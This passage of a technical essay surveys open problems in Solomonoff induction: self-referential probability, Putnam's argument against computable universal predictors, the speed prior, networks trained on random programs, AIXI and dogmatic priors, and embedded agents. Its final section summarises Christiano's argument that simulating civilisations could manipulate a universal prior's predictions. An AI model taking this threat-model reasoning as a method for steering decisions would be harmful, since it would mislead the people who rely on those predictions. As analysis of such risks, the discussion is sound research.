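Another reply, in the discussion of *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, starts from the principle that every describable thing should have a nonzero probability of having any describable property. The commenter argued that if a prior gives the device zero probability, an agent with that prior shouldn't be able to conceive of it. Suppose someone asks a device that knows every truth about the universe whether it will answer "no" to this very question. Neither "yes" nor "no" can be correct, so such a device is impossible and zero is the right probability.

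Dai answered that his device evaluates only the sentences of a particular logic. That logic can't describe the device, so the paradoxical question can't be stated in it. Describing a universe that contained the device would require a richer language. This answer seems correct, since an ordinary halting oracle avoids paradox in the same way. It can determine whether any ordinary program halts because no ordinary program can call it.

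The commenter then tried to describe the device inside set theory, as one that approves a sentence if it holds in every set that could serve as a miniature universe. Dai replied that this would be a different device. In his view, no set is large enough to satisfy the axioms of his set theory, so the substitute would approve the statement that those axioms are false, which his own device would reject. The commenter disputed this point, and they didn't settle it. Both said the technicalities were beyond their expertise.

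However, a description doesn't have to be a definition. It can add a new predicate to the language, "the device says yes to", and a few axioms about how the device treats "and", "not" and "every". Axiomatic theories of truth, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys in *Axiomatic Theories of Truth*, similarly make assumptions about how a truth predicate behaves instead of defining it in other terms. With suitable axioms, it follows for each sentence of the old language that the device says yes to it exactly if it is true.

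A prior over sentences, such as Demski's, gives these axioms a positive probability if they are consistent with the rest of the theory. So the zero in Dai's argument comes from weighting individual objects by their definitions, and a prior over sentences can avoid it for any particular device if the language has a spare word. But the enlarged language has new sentences, and a device that decided all of those would need another new word. Adding words by a fixed rule doesn't solve the problem either, because the language with all the words the rule ever adds is still a single language, and Tarski's theorem applies to it too.

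### Machines that revise their output

Schmidhuber enlarged the set of describable worlds by using general machines, which can erase and rewrite symbols, unlike the monotone machines that define M. A program for a general machine describes a sequence if it rewrites each symbol only finitely many times before settling on the right one. The program does not have to indicate when a symbol is final.

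A halting oracle's answers have a short description of this kind. The program starts with a 0 for every program on the list, runs them all in parallel and changes the kth digit to 1 if the kth program stops. Suppose the first program runs forever, the second stops after 5 steps and the third after 1,000. The first three digits start as 000, change to 010 and end as 011. All three are then correct, but there is no general way to tell whether a 0 is final. Schmidhuber described a universe whose seemingly random events follow this sequence. A prior based on his machines therefore gives the aliens' claim a positive probability, and correct answers can raise it.

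Revising digits from 0 to 1 requires only a weaker type of machine, which may change its output as long as each new version comes later in dictionary order. Schmidhuber proved that feeding coin flips to a universal machine of this type gives a prior that dominates M, and that the ratio between the two has no upper bound. For example, the first n binary digits of the halting probability, the chance that a machine fed with coin flips ever stops, take about n bits to describe on a monotone machine but only around log n bits on a machine that can revise its output in this way. One can still approximate this prior in the limit, although the estimates may move down as well as up.

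Some programs on general machines keep rewriting the same symbol forever. Schmidhuber proved that no general machine can determine which programs' outputs eventually stabilize, even if it can change its answer any finite number of times. As Demski remarked in the discussion with Dai, the prior based on these machines is not computable even in the limit.

No prior is best among all those that a computer can approximate in the limit. Hutter supplied Schmidhuber with a proof, which constructs a rival to any such prior P. We divide the objects into blocks so that the nth block has at least 2n members. The rival gives the least probable member of each block n times its probability under P. That member has at most 1/(2n) of its block's probability, so the rival uses at most half of P's total. The choice of member in each block can be made to change only finitely often as the estimates of P improve,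 so a computer can approximate the rival in the limit too. The ratio of the rival's probability to P's on the chosen members is at least a constant times n, so it grows without bound.

The revising machines solve the problem of the halting oracle, but not the general problem. The aliens could next offer a box that shows which programs of a general machine settle down, and no output of a general machine could describe all the box's answers. Schmidhuber accepts such a limit: he assumes that our universe has a finite description in his sense, sees no physical evidence against this, and ignores all other worlds. Dai objects that this assumption may be reasonable without being certain, and that giving the other worlds zero probability treats it as certain.

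### A language that contains its own probabilities

Tarski's theorem rules out an exact definition of truth, but a slightly inexact substitute may be possible. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in 2013 that a language can describe its own probabilities to within any margin, however small. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains the method in detail.

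Let P give probabilities to the sentences of a language that includes a symbol for P itself. Ideally, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

No P can satisfy this condition. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) is below 1, the condition requires P to assign probability 1 to "P(G) < 1", and therefore to G, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, then P also assigns probability 1 to "P(G) < 1", so by the condition P(G) is below 1.

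The solution is to require only one direction. If a probability lies strictly between a and b, P must assign probability 1 to the statement that it does, but P may also assign probability 1 to some interval statements that are slightly wrong. Take a sentence H that is equivalent to "P(H) < 0.7". If P(H) were above 0.7, P would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore 0 to H. If P(H) were below 0.7, P would likewise assign probability 1 to H. Both cases are contradictory, so P(H) must be exactly 0.7. P assigns probability 1 to the value lying between 0.699 and 0.701, and to it lying in any narrower interval around 0.7, but it avoids the contradiction by assigning a probability of only 70% to the value being below 0.7.

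Christiano and his colleagues used a fixed-point theorem from topology to prove that such a P exists, but the proof doesn't show how to compute one. P also can't assign probability 1 to the statement that it satisfies the one-directional condition for every sentence, because that would bring back a contradiction.

The result weakens the version of the Berry argument stated inside the language. If P gives a probability above the threshold t to "the aliens' object is the first one with a probability below t", then P must give some object a probability of exactly t. Otherwise P would assign probability 1 to the correct answer about which object comes first, and would have to give that object more than t, even though its probability is below t. With an object exactly at the threshold, P can divide its probability among different answers about which object the phrase picks out, and the paradox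 disappears. But someone outside the language who knows the exact values of P can still construct the rival Q. An exact truth predicate for the language would still produce a contradiction, so the language can't define a device that decides all its sentences.

Other treatments of self-reference make different compromises. Campbell-Moore, in *How to express self-referential probability*, adapts the philosopher Saul Kripke's approach to truth. As a result, some sentences get only a range of probabilities, which can be as wide as 0 to 1. The mailing-list message *self-referential probability theory* suggests that a system able to refer to its own probabilities might learn about itself and move up Tarski's levels of language over time. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) looks for basic laws for probabilities that apply to statements about those same probabilities, and describes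 its technical results as groundwork.

Dai still counts Solomonoff induction among the unsolved problems. *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, his November 2025 list of neglected problems that he considers relevant to AI risk, has an entry for it that links to his 2012 list, and a separate entry for probability theory. The entries have no commentary, so it isn't clear which of the old arguments he now finds most convincing. When a commenter asked whether anyone outside the circle around MIRI had made progress on any of the listed problems, Dai replied that not much came to mind.

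## Whether a universal prior can be computed

The priors in the previous section that cover more worlds than M are also harder to compute. M itself is already too hard for any computer, since nobody can tell in general which programs will go on to print another symbol. One might hope for a better-designed prior that a computer could calculate and that would still learn every computable pattern. In 1963 Putnam proved, in a critique of Carnap's inductive logic, that no such prior exists. He made two demands on a general method of prediction:

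1. It must learn every computable pattern. If a program prints the observations, the method's probability for the symbol that actually comes next must approach 1.
2. It must be computable, so that somebody could follow it.

The two demands conflict, although both seem reasonable. A method that permanently missed some computable pattern would not be general, and a rule that nobody can follow hardly counts as a method.

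### A sequence that defeats the method

Take any computable method p and build a sequence one symbol at a time. At each step, calculate p's probabilities for the next symbol and write down the one with a probability of at most one half, choosing 0 in a tie. A program can do this, because it only has to run p and pick the less probable symbol. The sequence is therefore computable. But p never gives the actual next symbol a probability above one half, so it never learns the pattern. Its probability for the first n symbols is at most 2^−n, so the whole sequence has probability zero under p. (If p gives its probabilities only as close approximations, a program can't always detect a tie. It can still always find a symbol with a probability of at most 0.51, which is enough.)

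After n symbols, k of them ones, the rule for the urn with a uniform prior gives a probability of (k+1)/(n+2) that the next symbol is 1. This rule is also Carnap's m* for a single predicate.

| Symbols so far | Probability of 1 | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 |

The sequence that defeats this rule simply alternates. A child would notice the pattern, but the rule only counts symbols and ignores their order.

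Repairing the method does not solve the problem, because a repaired method is still computable and the same construction defeats it. One obvious repair gives half the weight to the hypothesis that the symbols alternate, starting with 0, and the other half to the old rule. The repaired method learns the alternating sequence immediately. But it gives 1 a probability of only 1/4 at the first step, so the new construction begins with 1. That refutes the alternating hypothesis, so all later predictions come from the old rule, and the full sequence is 10010101….

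A mixture of all computable measures includes every such repair. It meets the first demand but, by Putnam's proof, not the second. Sterkenburg explains why this is a problem for anyone hoping to show that the mixture does as well as any method people could use. The regret bound guarantees that the mixture's total loss exceeds any computable competitor's by at most a fixed number of bits. But if only computable methods are usable, the mixture itself is not usable.

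### Asking for less than computability

Solomonoff and Levin's framework weakens the second demand, using a way around a similar contradiction in the theory of computation. Suppose a single program could run every program that always gives an answer, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. One could then write a new program whose answer to n is one more than program n's answer to n. The new program always gives an answer too, so it should be on the list, but it differs from every program there. The contradiction disappears if the list also includes programs that sometimes run for ever. The new program can then be on the list, provided that it runs for ever when given its own number.

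M involves the same concession. Its mixture includes semimeasures, whose programs may stop producing output, and the framework requires only lower semicomputability. M is lower semicomputable and dominates every other lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it seems to satisfy both demands in a weaker form.

Sterkenburg, who developed the objection in his 2018 dissertation, argues that this escape fails. A prediction is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). As a search finds more programs, estimates of this ratio, like those of M_norm, can go down as well as up, and nobody can tell which way the next program will move them. Suppose the search has found one program whose output begins with x. It has weight 1/8 and prints 1 next, so the estimated probability of 1 is 1. The search then finds a program of weight 1/4 that prints 0 after x, and the estimate falls to 1/3. Another program of weight 1/4 prints 1 after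 x and raises the estimate to 3/5.

This alone doesn't rule out a cleverer way to approximate the predictions from below. Leike and Hutter were the first to prove that there is none, and Sterkenburg has a shorter proof. If such a procedure existed, we could apply it to longer and longer runs of ones until it showed that M gives another 1 a probability above one half. This must happen eventually, because a program can print endless ones and M learns every computable sequence. We would then write a 0 instead, resume with ones until the procedure showed the same thing again, and repeat this forever. The resulting sequence is computable, so M should learn it. But M gives the wrong symbol a probability above one half before every 0, so it never does, and the procedure therefore can't exist.

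M's predictions are still computable in the limit, since the estimates eventually settle. If every predictor of this kind counts as a legitimate method, Putnam's argument applies again to the search for the best one, with a halting oracle to do the calculations. It also applies at every higher level.

Sterkenburg also objects that, in practice, one must stop improving the estimate at some point to issue a forecast. If a program decides when to stop, the forecasts are computable, and some sequence defeats them. If no program can decide, the method isn't within practical reach after all. Sterkenburg argues that M could be called a failure on both demands as easily as the best compromise between them. Someone who gives up computability altogether doesn't need semimeasures, since the mixture of all computable measures also learns every computable pattern.

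### Approximations need not agree

Defenders of M usually fall back on its role as a gold standard. One way to approximate it is to limit the length of programs to L bits, the running time to s steps and the output to n symbols. For strings x of up to n symbols, this gives

M_{s,L,n}(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the minimal programs p of at most L bits whose output begins with x within s steps

A computer can calculate this sum. As the limits are raised, the sum approaches M(x) from below, but no program can compute how far it still is from M(x).

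Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, grants that an ideal of this kind might be valuable, but argues that two standard defenses of universal priors don't work together. Defenders answer the complaint that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary by saying that all universal priors converge as evidence comes in. They also say that people can use computable approximations, since nobody can compute the priors themselves. According to Neth, these approximations need not converge.

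Universal priors converge because they dominate one another, and so agree about which properties have probability zero. By a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962, two probability measures that agree on this will almost surely come to agree on everything. Even their largest disagreement about any property of the sequence shrinks to zero. (Neth applies the theorem to normalised priors, and it isn't obvious that normalising preserves the agreement about probability zero. If the source is computable, though, Solomonoff's own theorem ensures that their predictions of the next symbol converge.)

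Computable approximations lack this agreement. Each gives probability zero to the sequence that Putnam's construction builds against it, but another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. For example, the repaired version of the urn rule starts with a probability of one half that the symbols will alternate for ever, while the urn rule itself gives this probability zero. After ten alternating symbols, the repaired version gives the correct next symbol a probability above 99.9%, and the urn rule still gives it one half. As the alternation continues, the repaired version's probability that it will last for ever approaches 1, while the urn rule's stays at 0, although both are based on the same evidence. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that generalizes this. If one prior gives a positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also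 give a positive probability that the two will move towards maximal disagreement.

Neth argues that if all acceptable approximations had to agree about which sequences have probability zero, they would all ignore some of the same computable sequences, although the prior was supposed to be able to learn any computable pattern. Neth also doubts that a physical agent, human or artificial, can have an incomputable prior, since it presumably can't represent one or act on it. So Neth questions the reply that a person's real prior is M and the approximations are only tools for reporting it. Raising the limits steadily as observations arrive doesn't help either, because if a program determines how fast they rise, the whole procedure is one computable method, and Putnam's construction defeats it.

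A more promising reply is to give up some generality. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, shows that a prior can dominate a limited class of sources, such as everything that programs can generate within a reasonable time, and keep the usual guarantee for data from that class. If the data come from the class, two approximations that dominate it will converge on the true probabilities, and therefore on each other. But assuming that the data come from the class is a substantive assumption about the world, which Neth says his opponents wanted to avoid. He thinks his argument doesn't threaten subjective Bayesians, because they never expected a prior to be free of such assumptions.

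### Penalising slow worlds

Schmidhuber's speed prior, which he proposed in 2000 and developed in *The Speed Prior* (2002), replaces the sharp time limit with a gradual penalty. He thought it implausible that M gives high probability to data with short programs that take enormously long to run. One can define the speed prior with coin tosses:

1. Toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes i tosses, the time budget is 2^i steps.
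2. Run a universal monotone machine. Whenever it asks for an input bit, toss the coin to supply the bit and halve the budget.
3. Stop when the number of steps exceeds the budget.

S(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Suppose a program of ℓ bits takes T steps to print x. Its bits halve the budget ℓ times, so the initial budget must be at least 2^ℓ × T, which has a probability of about 1/(2^ℓ × T). The coin must also supply the right bits, with probability 2^−ℓ. The program therefore contributes about

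2^(−2ℓ) / T

Doubling a program's running time halves its weight, and each extra bit of length divides the weight by four. A 100-bit program that takes a million steps has about the same weight as a 105-bit program that takes a thousand.

Unlike M, the speed prior is computable. The chance of a budget above 2^n steps is 2^−n, so leaving out those cases changes S(x) by at most 2^−n, and all the others finish within a known time. Putnam's construction must therefore defeat it, but only with a very slow sequence. If an ℓ-bit program prints the first n symbols in T(n) steps, S gives the actual next symbol a probability of one half or less at most

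2ℓ + log₂ T(n)

times among those n symbols. The proof is the same as for M's limit of k such symbols on the output of a k-bit program. For a 100-bit program that runs for a trillion steps, the limit is about 240. On Putnam's sequence, every symbol is of this kind, so n can't exceed 2ℓ + log₂ T(n). Any program that prints the sequence must therefore take at least 2^(n−2ℓ) steps to reach the nth symbol.

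Unlike M, the speed prior also makes genuine randomness improbable. Every coin flip that a program copies to its output halves the budget, so the worlds that contain N random flips have a total probability of only about 2^−N. Worlds that last a long time are improbable too, since they take many steps to run. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber drew three bold predictions from this. Events that look random, such as radioactive decay, should come from a fast program that produces random-looking numbers. Large quantum computers should not work well, because the computing time needed to simulate them grows exponentially. The universe probably won't become many times older than it is now.

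These predictions are more specific than anything that follows from M, but they depend on worlds being less probable when they take longer to compute. Nobody has observed such an effect. The choice of machine also matters more for a speed prior than for M. Changing the machine can multiply a program's weight under M by only a fixed factor, but one machine may need T² steps to imitate T steps of another, so the ratio between two speed priors need not stay within fixed limits.

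The speed prior also takes far too long to compute in practice. Finding a 100-bit program by running all programs in parallel, with less time for longer ones, takes roughly 2^100 times as many steps as running that program alone.

### Training networks on random programs

A neural network might avoid this search during prediction by learning in advance from the outputs of many random programs. A neural network is a computable function with many adjustable numbers, which training changes to reduce the network's loss in bits, the same measure as in the regret bound. If the training sequences come from random programs, the predictor with the lowest average loss is the mixture over those programs. A perfectly trained network would therefore reproduce a time-limited version of M.

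Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated random programs in a minimal language with seven instructions. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and could output at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. Training used 64 million sequences, in rounds of 128. They compared five network designs in three sizes, including transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward.

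To test whether networks can learn to mix hypotheses, they also trained some on random sources in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of recent ones. These sources have an exact optimal predictor, which the largest transformers and LSTMs matched on 6,000 test sequences. On sequences four times as long as those in training, the transformers failed, while the LSTMs performed much better. M's guarantees hold for sequences of any length, so the networks had not learned all of M's useful properties.

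For the random programs there is no exact standard, because nobody can compute M. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead used an upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss, based on the program that generated each sequence, with its redundant instructions removed. All the networks did better than this bound, even though they never saw the programs, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. But the bound counts only one program for each sequence, while the ideal mixture adds up all the programs with the same output. The ideal loss could therefore be much lower, so the result doesn't show how close the networks came to it.

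Some of what the networks learned carried over to other tasks. On 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings and arithmetic, the transformers trained on random programs showed a small gain in accuracy. Bloem tested transfer to more realistic data, using random LSTMs instead of random programs. He passed random characters through LSTMs with random weights, fed some of the results through further random LSTMs, and trained transformers on the resulting 512-character sequences. The transformers predicted six simple datasets they had never seen better than chance, and larger models did better. On some datasets they also beat a simple statistical model that predicts each character from up to five preceding ones, but they did not beat it on some of the artificial test data, which Bloem had designed so that a better method existed. He also found that a transformer prepared this way learned faster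 and generalised better when trained further on real data.

Bloem proves that enough passes through random LSTMs can imitate a universal machine for any fixed number of steps. But the fraction by which his distribution dominates the time-limited universal prior shrinks exponentially as the number of steps grows, so the proof doesn't extend to the full one.

### Small average errors and large rare ones

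All these networks are imperfectly trained, a case that Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, identified as an open problem for the theory. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, took it up. (Their paper is a preprint, and they report using AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, which they then checked.) Let η be the number of extra bits that a predictor loses per sequence, on average, compared with the ideal mixture. If one averages over sources according to their prior weights, the predictor's total squared error exceeds the mixture's by at most 0.69 × η. For a single source of weight w, however, the excess can be as large as a constant times

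η / w

With w equal to 2^(−K), this grows exponentially with the source's complexity K.

The proof builds a predictor whose errors are concentrated where they add least to the average loss. Suppose a source prints a particular sequence, and the ideal mixture gives the beginning of that sequence a probability of 2^−20. Li and Teng's predictor copies the mixture everywhere else, but after this beginning it treats the next 1,048 symbols as tosses of a fair coin. Each of these predictions adds at most one bit of loss, but only about one training sequence in a million reaches them, so they add less than 0.001 bits on average. Judged only by average loss, the predictor would seem nearly perfect, even though in a world with this source it would guess blindly about a thousand times in a row.

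This is a worst case, and Li and Teng don't claim that trained networks fail this way. But it shows why the experiments can't establish universality. Any program with a probability well below one in 64 million probably never appeared in Grau-Moya and colleagues' training data. A network might still predict such a program's output well, because it has learned patterns that many programs share, but a low average loss doesn't guarantee this.

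Li and Teng's work also bears on Neth's dilemma. Suppose that changing from one universal machine to another alters the complexity of every source by at most c bits. If someone trains a predictor with one machine's prior and tests it with the other's, the bound on the extra error is proportional to

c + 4^c × η

For the ideal mixture, η is zero and only the first term remains. For an approximate predictor, a ten-bit difference between the machines can multiply the effect of η by about a million. The choice of machine could therefore matter a great deal for an actual network, although its effect is fixed and modest in the ideal theory.

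Two papers disagree about whether ordinary language models, which learn from human text, already approximate M. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that they do. It represents a trained model's outputs as those of a set of programs and points out that the total weight of these programs never exceeds M. But this is true of any set of programs, so it doesn't show that the model is close to M. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that they don't. It compares language models' predictions with a mixture of 177,591 small programs, which behave in only 3,945 different ways over the first 40 symbols. This comparison is more informative than the inequality, but a mismatch shows only that a model doesn't share that mixture's weights. By Sterkenburg's argument, any computable predictor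 counts as an approximation to some universal prior, so a yes-or-no answer means little until someone specifies the machine and the limits.

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) notes that M's convergence theorem does not automatically extend to transformers. Putnam proved the stronger result that no computable predictor can have the theorem's full guarantee. Better training can make a network good at predicting the sequences that matter in practice, but it can't produce one that learns every computable pattern.

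In the toy language, even perfect training on outputs would not give a network a probability for the second region, because descriptions 0 and 111 print the same symbols.

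## Agents that act in the world they predict

An observer who can act might look for the second region. So far, the observer's actions have not affected which symbols arrive. If observations depend on actions, a description determines how the world would respond to every possible series of actions, and the agent's choices determine which responses occur. The same description can therefore produce different observation sequences.

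### Programs that respond to actions

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) divides time into rounds. In round t the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r_t. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible. A policy is a rule that chooses each action from the history so far.

The universal prior needs one change. Its programs now read the agent's actions as well as the coin flips, and they can use only the actions taken up to the current round:

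ξ(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the minimal programs p that output e₁…e_t when they read the actions a₁…a_t

The double bar marks the actions as inputs, so ξ does not assign them probabilities. Like M, ξ is equivalent to a mixture. Its components are all the lower semicomputable environments, and it dominates each of them for every sequence of actions.

Hutter's agent is AIXI, a name that joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi). It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under ξ. If it lives for m rounds, its choice in round t is the action a_t that maximises

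Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) × ξ(e₁…e_m ‖ a₁…a_m)

This is easiest to read from the end. For every possible history, the agent finds the best last action, then the best action before that, and so on back to the present, averaging over the percepts that might follow each action. (If the agent has no fixed lifetime, later rewards count for less, which keeps the total finite.)

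Suppose an agent is in a room with a door. In each round it can stay or open the door. Once it opens the door, it can never go back and gets the same percept for the rest of its life. There are three possible worlds.

| Description | Weight | Second region? | If the agent stays | If it opens the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | yes | sees 0, reward 0.4 | sees 1, reward 1 |
| 10 | 1/4 | no | sees 0, reward 0.4 | sees 0, reward 0 |
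| 11 | 1/4 | no | sees 1, reward 0.4 | sees 1, reward 0.4 |

"The first observation is 1" has a probability of 1/4 if the agent stays and 3/4 if it opens the door. If it tosses a fair coin to decide, the probability is 1/2. In general, the probability of a history under a policy π is a product with one factor for each round:

π(a_t given the history) × ξ(e_t given the history and a_t)

A property of the history therefore has no definite probability until someone specifies the policy. "There is a second region" is a property of the environment, so its prior probability is 1/2 under every policy. But the policy affects what the agent can learn about it. An agent that always stays can at most rule out world 11, which raises the probability of a second region to 2/3.

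The agent's own choice is not evidence about the world. Suwandi (2026) notes in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* that the policy contributes the same factor in every environment, so it cancels out when the agent compares them. Only the percept that follows the decision to open the door, and not the decision itself, can make a second region more probable.

Staying earns 0.4 per round, and opening the door earns an expected 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 0.4 = 0.6. AIXI therefore opens the door at once.

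### An agent that never looks

If the descriptions 0 and 10 are exchanged, the world with a second region has a weight of 1/4, and the world where opening the door gives no reward has a weight of 1/2. The expected reward for opening the door falls to 0.35, so AIXI stays. If it then sees a 0, world 11 is ruled out, the probability of a second region becomes 1/3, and the expected reward for opening the door falls to 0.33. AIXI then never opens the door, and the probability remains 1/3.

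For an observer who only watches, later symbols undo the effect of such an exchange on predictions. Here the agent would have to open the door to see the symbol that corrects it, but the prior leads the agent to expect a worse result from opening the door than from leaving it closed. The agent therefore never finds out about the second region, even though it could observe it.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the same thing can happen with a full universal prior. They start with any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, and define an environment ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν behaves exactly like the mixture ξ. After the first deviation it pays zero for ever. The new prior is

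ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ

where ε is a small positive number. This prior is still universal, because it includes a fixed share of ξ. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability, so no observation can move weight from one to the other. The share of ν stays at 1/(1+ε) for ever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, deviating from π can be worth at most ε/(1+ε) on average, since ν pays nothing for it. The agent therefore follows π for as long as it expects more than ε from doing so.

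With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any deviation from the policy leads to ruin, so it keeps following the policy even if that policy earns only 2% of the maximum reward. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, this prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this problem because later ruin doesn't affect its choices.

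Leike and Hutter regard the machine behind this prior as unnatural, but it would pass the usual test, which is whether each machine can imitate the other with few extra bits. For ε = 0.01, this machine can imitate the original with a prefix of only 7 bits. If π and ε have short descriptions, the original also needs few extra bits to imitate this machine. A preference of 7 bits, which a few observations would normally overcome, can therefore determine an agent's behaviour for its whole lifetime.

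Another bad prior, Leike and Hutter's indifference prior, scrambles the agent's actions with random bits, so that nothing it does in its first m rounds affects the probabilities of what it sees. If the agent lives for only m rounds, every policy is equally good. This prior is easier to reject as unnatural, because its machine has no programs of m bits or fewer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds another bad prior, the "Gödel prior", which prevents AIXItl, Hutter's version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, from taking any action.

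These results undermine some of the original claims for AIXI. Hutter presented it as a theory without adjustable parameters and thought there were strong arguments that it was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Shane Legg and Hutter later proposed measuring intelligence by an agent's expected reward across all environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the top score if the test uses the same machine as AIXI. But Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI with a different machine can score almost as low as any agent could, and that on some machines doing nothing scores almost as high as possible. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. AIXI is still guaranteed to learn to predict the results of its own policy, but it is not guaranteed to learn what other policies would have achieved.

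Extra exploration is a partial remedy. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores enough that its average shortfall from the best reward still available shrinks to zero, whichever machine it uses. But it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be disastrous. If it opened the door in world 10, it would earn nothing for the rest of its life, and it would then count as optimal because no action could earn more. Exploration is much safer in worlds where the agent can always recover from its mistakes. In one class of such worlds, an agent that plans far enough ahead learns to act optimally even without an exploration bonus.

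A trained network that approximates ξ can make the opposite mistake and be too optimistic about actions that nobody has tried. As Suwandi points out, training does not constrain its predictions for situations that never come up in the training data, and an agent that plans with the network is drawn to the situations where its errors are favourable. For an agent, Suwandi proves, Li and Teng's worst-case error of order η/w, for a source of weight w and an average extra training loss of η, can grow to the order of

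κ × η / w

where κ is the largest factor by which the agent's policy makes a situation more likely than it was in training. If the door was open in one training episode in a thousand and the agent always opens it, κ is about 1,000. If the door was never open in training, κ is infinite and the bound is useless. Suwandi has another bound for such cases, but it helps only if the agent is unlikely to enter situations that the training data barely covered.

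### Worlds that contain the agent

AIXI's choices are harder to compute than the environments in its mixture, so a world that contains AIXI may not be in that mixture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of an AIXI agent whose environment may include another AIXI. The true environment is then outside the class that either agent considers, and the guarantees that depend on domination no longer apply.

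AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* compares it to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. Nothing in the game can change how the player makes decisions. A real agent's computations take place inside the world, so other things in the world could change them.

The most direct fix is to treat the agent's own actions as evidence. An agent called joint AIXI does this by using M to predict a single sequence in which actions and percepts alternate. If most of the worlds where agents open doors also have a second region, deciding to open the door raises the probability that the agent assigns to a second region.

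Joint AIXI can also fail to learn very simple environments. Suppose each percept repeats the action before it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* adapts an earlier theorem to show that, for some sequences of actions, the predictor's probability for the correct percept does not converge to 1. Any such sequence must be incomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. Normalising M ensures that the predictor learns every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts. Whether this extends to environments with chance events is an open question.

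A more thorough repair puts the agent and its environments on the same level of computability. It uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions such as "Does this program output 1 with a probability above one half?", even about programs that query the oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about itself, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If its probability of outputting 1 were above one half, the oracle would have to answer "yes" and the program would always output 0. If the probability were below one half, the oracle would have to answer "no" and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly one half. The oracle may then answer "yes" or "no" with equal probability, which makes the program output 1 half the time.

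*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to solve a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. A Bayesian player in an infinitely repeated game learns to predict the other players if the player's prior gives their actual strategies positive probability. The other players may be Bayesian too, so everyone's prior must cover a class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Earlier work had found only small classes of this kind and had proved that some approaches could not succeed.

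Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. In one version, a program can approximate all of these strategies in the limit. If the players know the rules of the game they are repeating, their play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy.

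If the players don't know the game, the convergence proof uses players that follow Thompson sampling, which means they pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act for a while as if it were true. With the exchanged codes, such a player would eventually act as if there were a second region and open the door, which plain AIXI never does. A prior can therefore include worlds that contain its own user, but this alone doesn't ensure that the user explores enough. The theory also assumes unlimited computing power. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* considers this a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat the possibility of improving itself.

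### Simulators who want to influence predictions

A different problem arises if other agents can benefit from what a universal prior predicts. Paul Christiano argued that inhabitants of other possible worlds might deliberately manipulate its predictions. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, summarises the argument, which needs roughly these premises:

1. Someone will base an important decision on the predictions of a universal prior.
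2. Some short programs generate worlds in which powerful civilisations eventually arise.
3. Some of these civilisations want to influence the decision and can work out what the decision-maker has observed.
4. They reproduce these observations many times, or in a place that a short locator can pick out.
5. As a result, the programs that find the observations in their worlds have at least as much total weight as those that find them in the decision-maker's own world.

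Much of the prior's weight would then belong to programs that match the decision-maker's observations perfectly up to the crucial moment and continue in whatever way suits the simulators. If s is the simulators' share of the remaining weight, the probability of a property A is

(1 − s) × P(A if nobody interferes) + s × P(A if the simulators choose)

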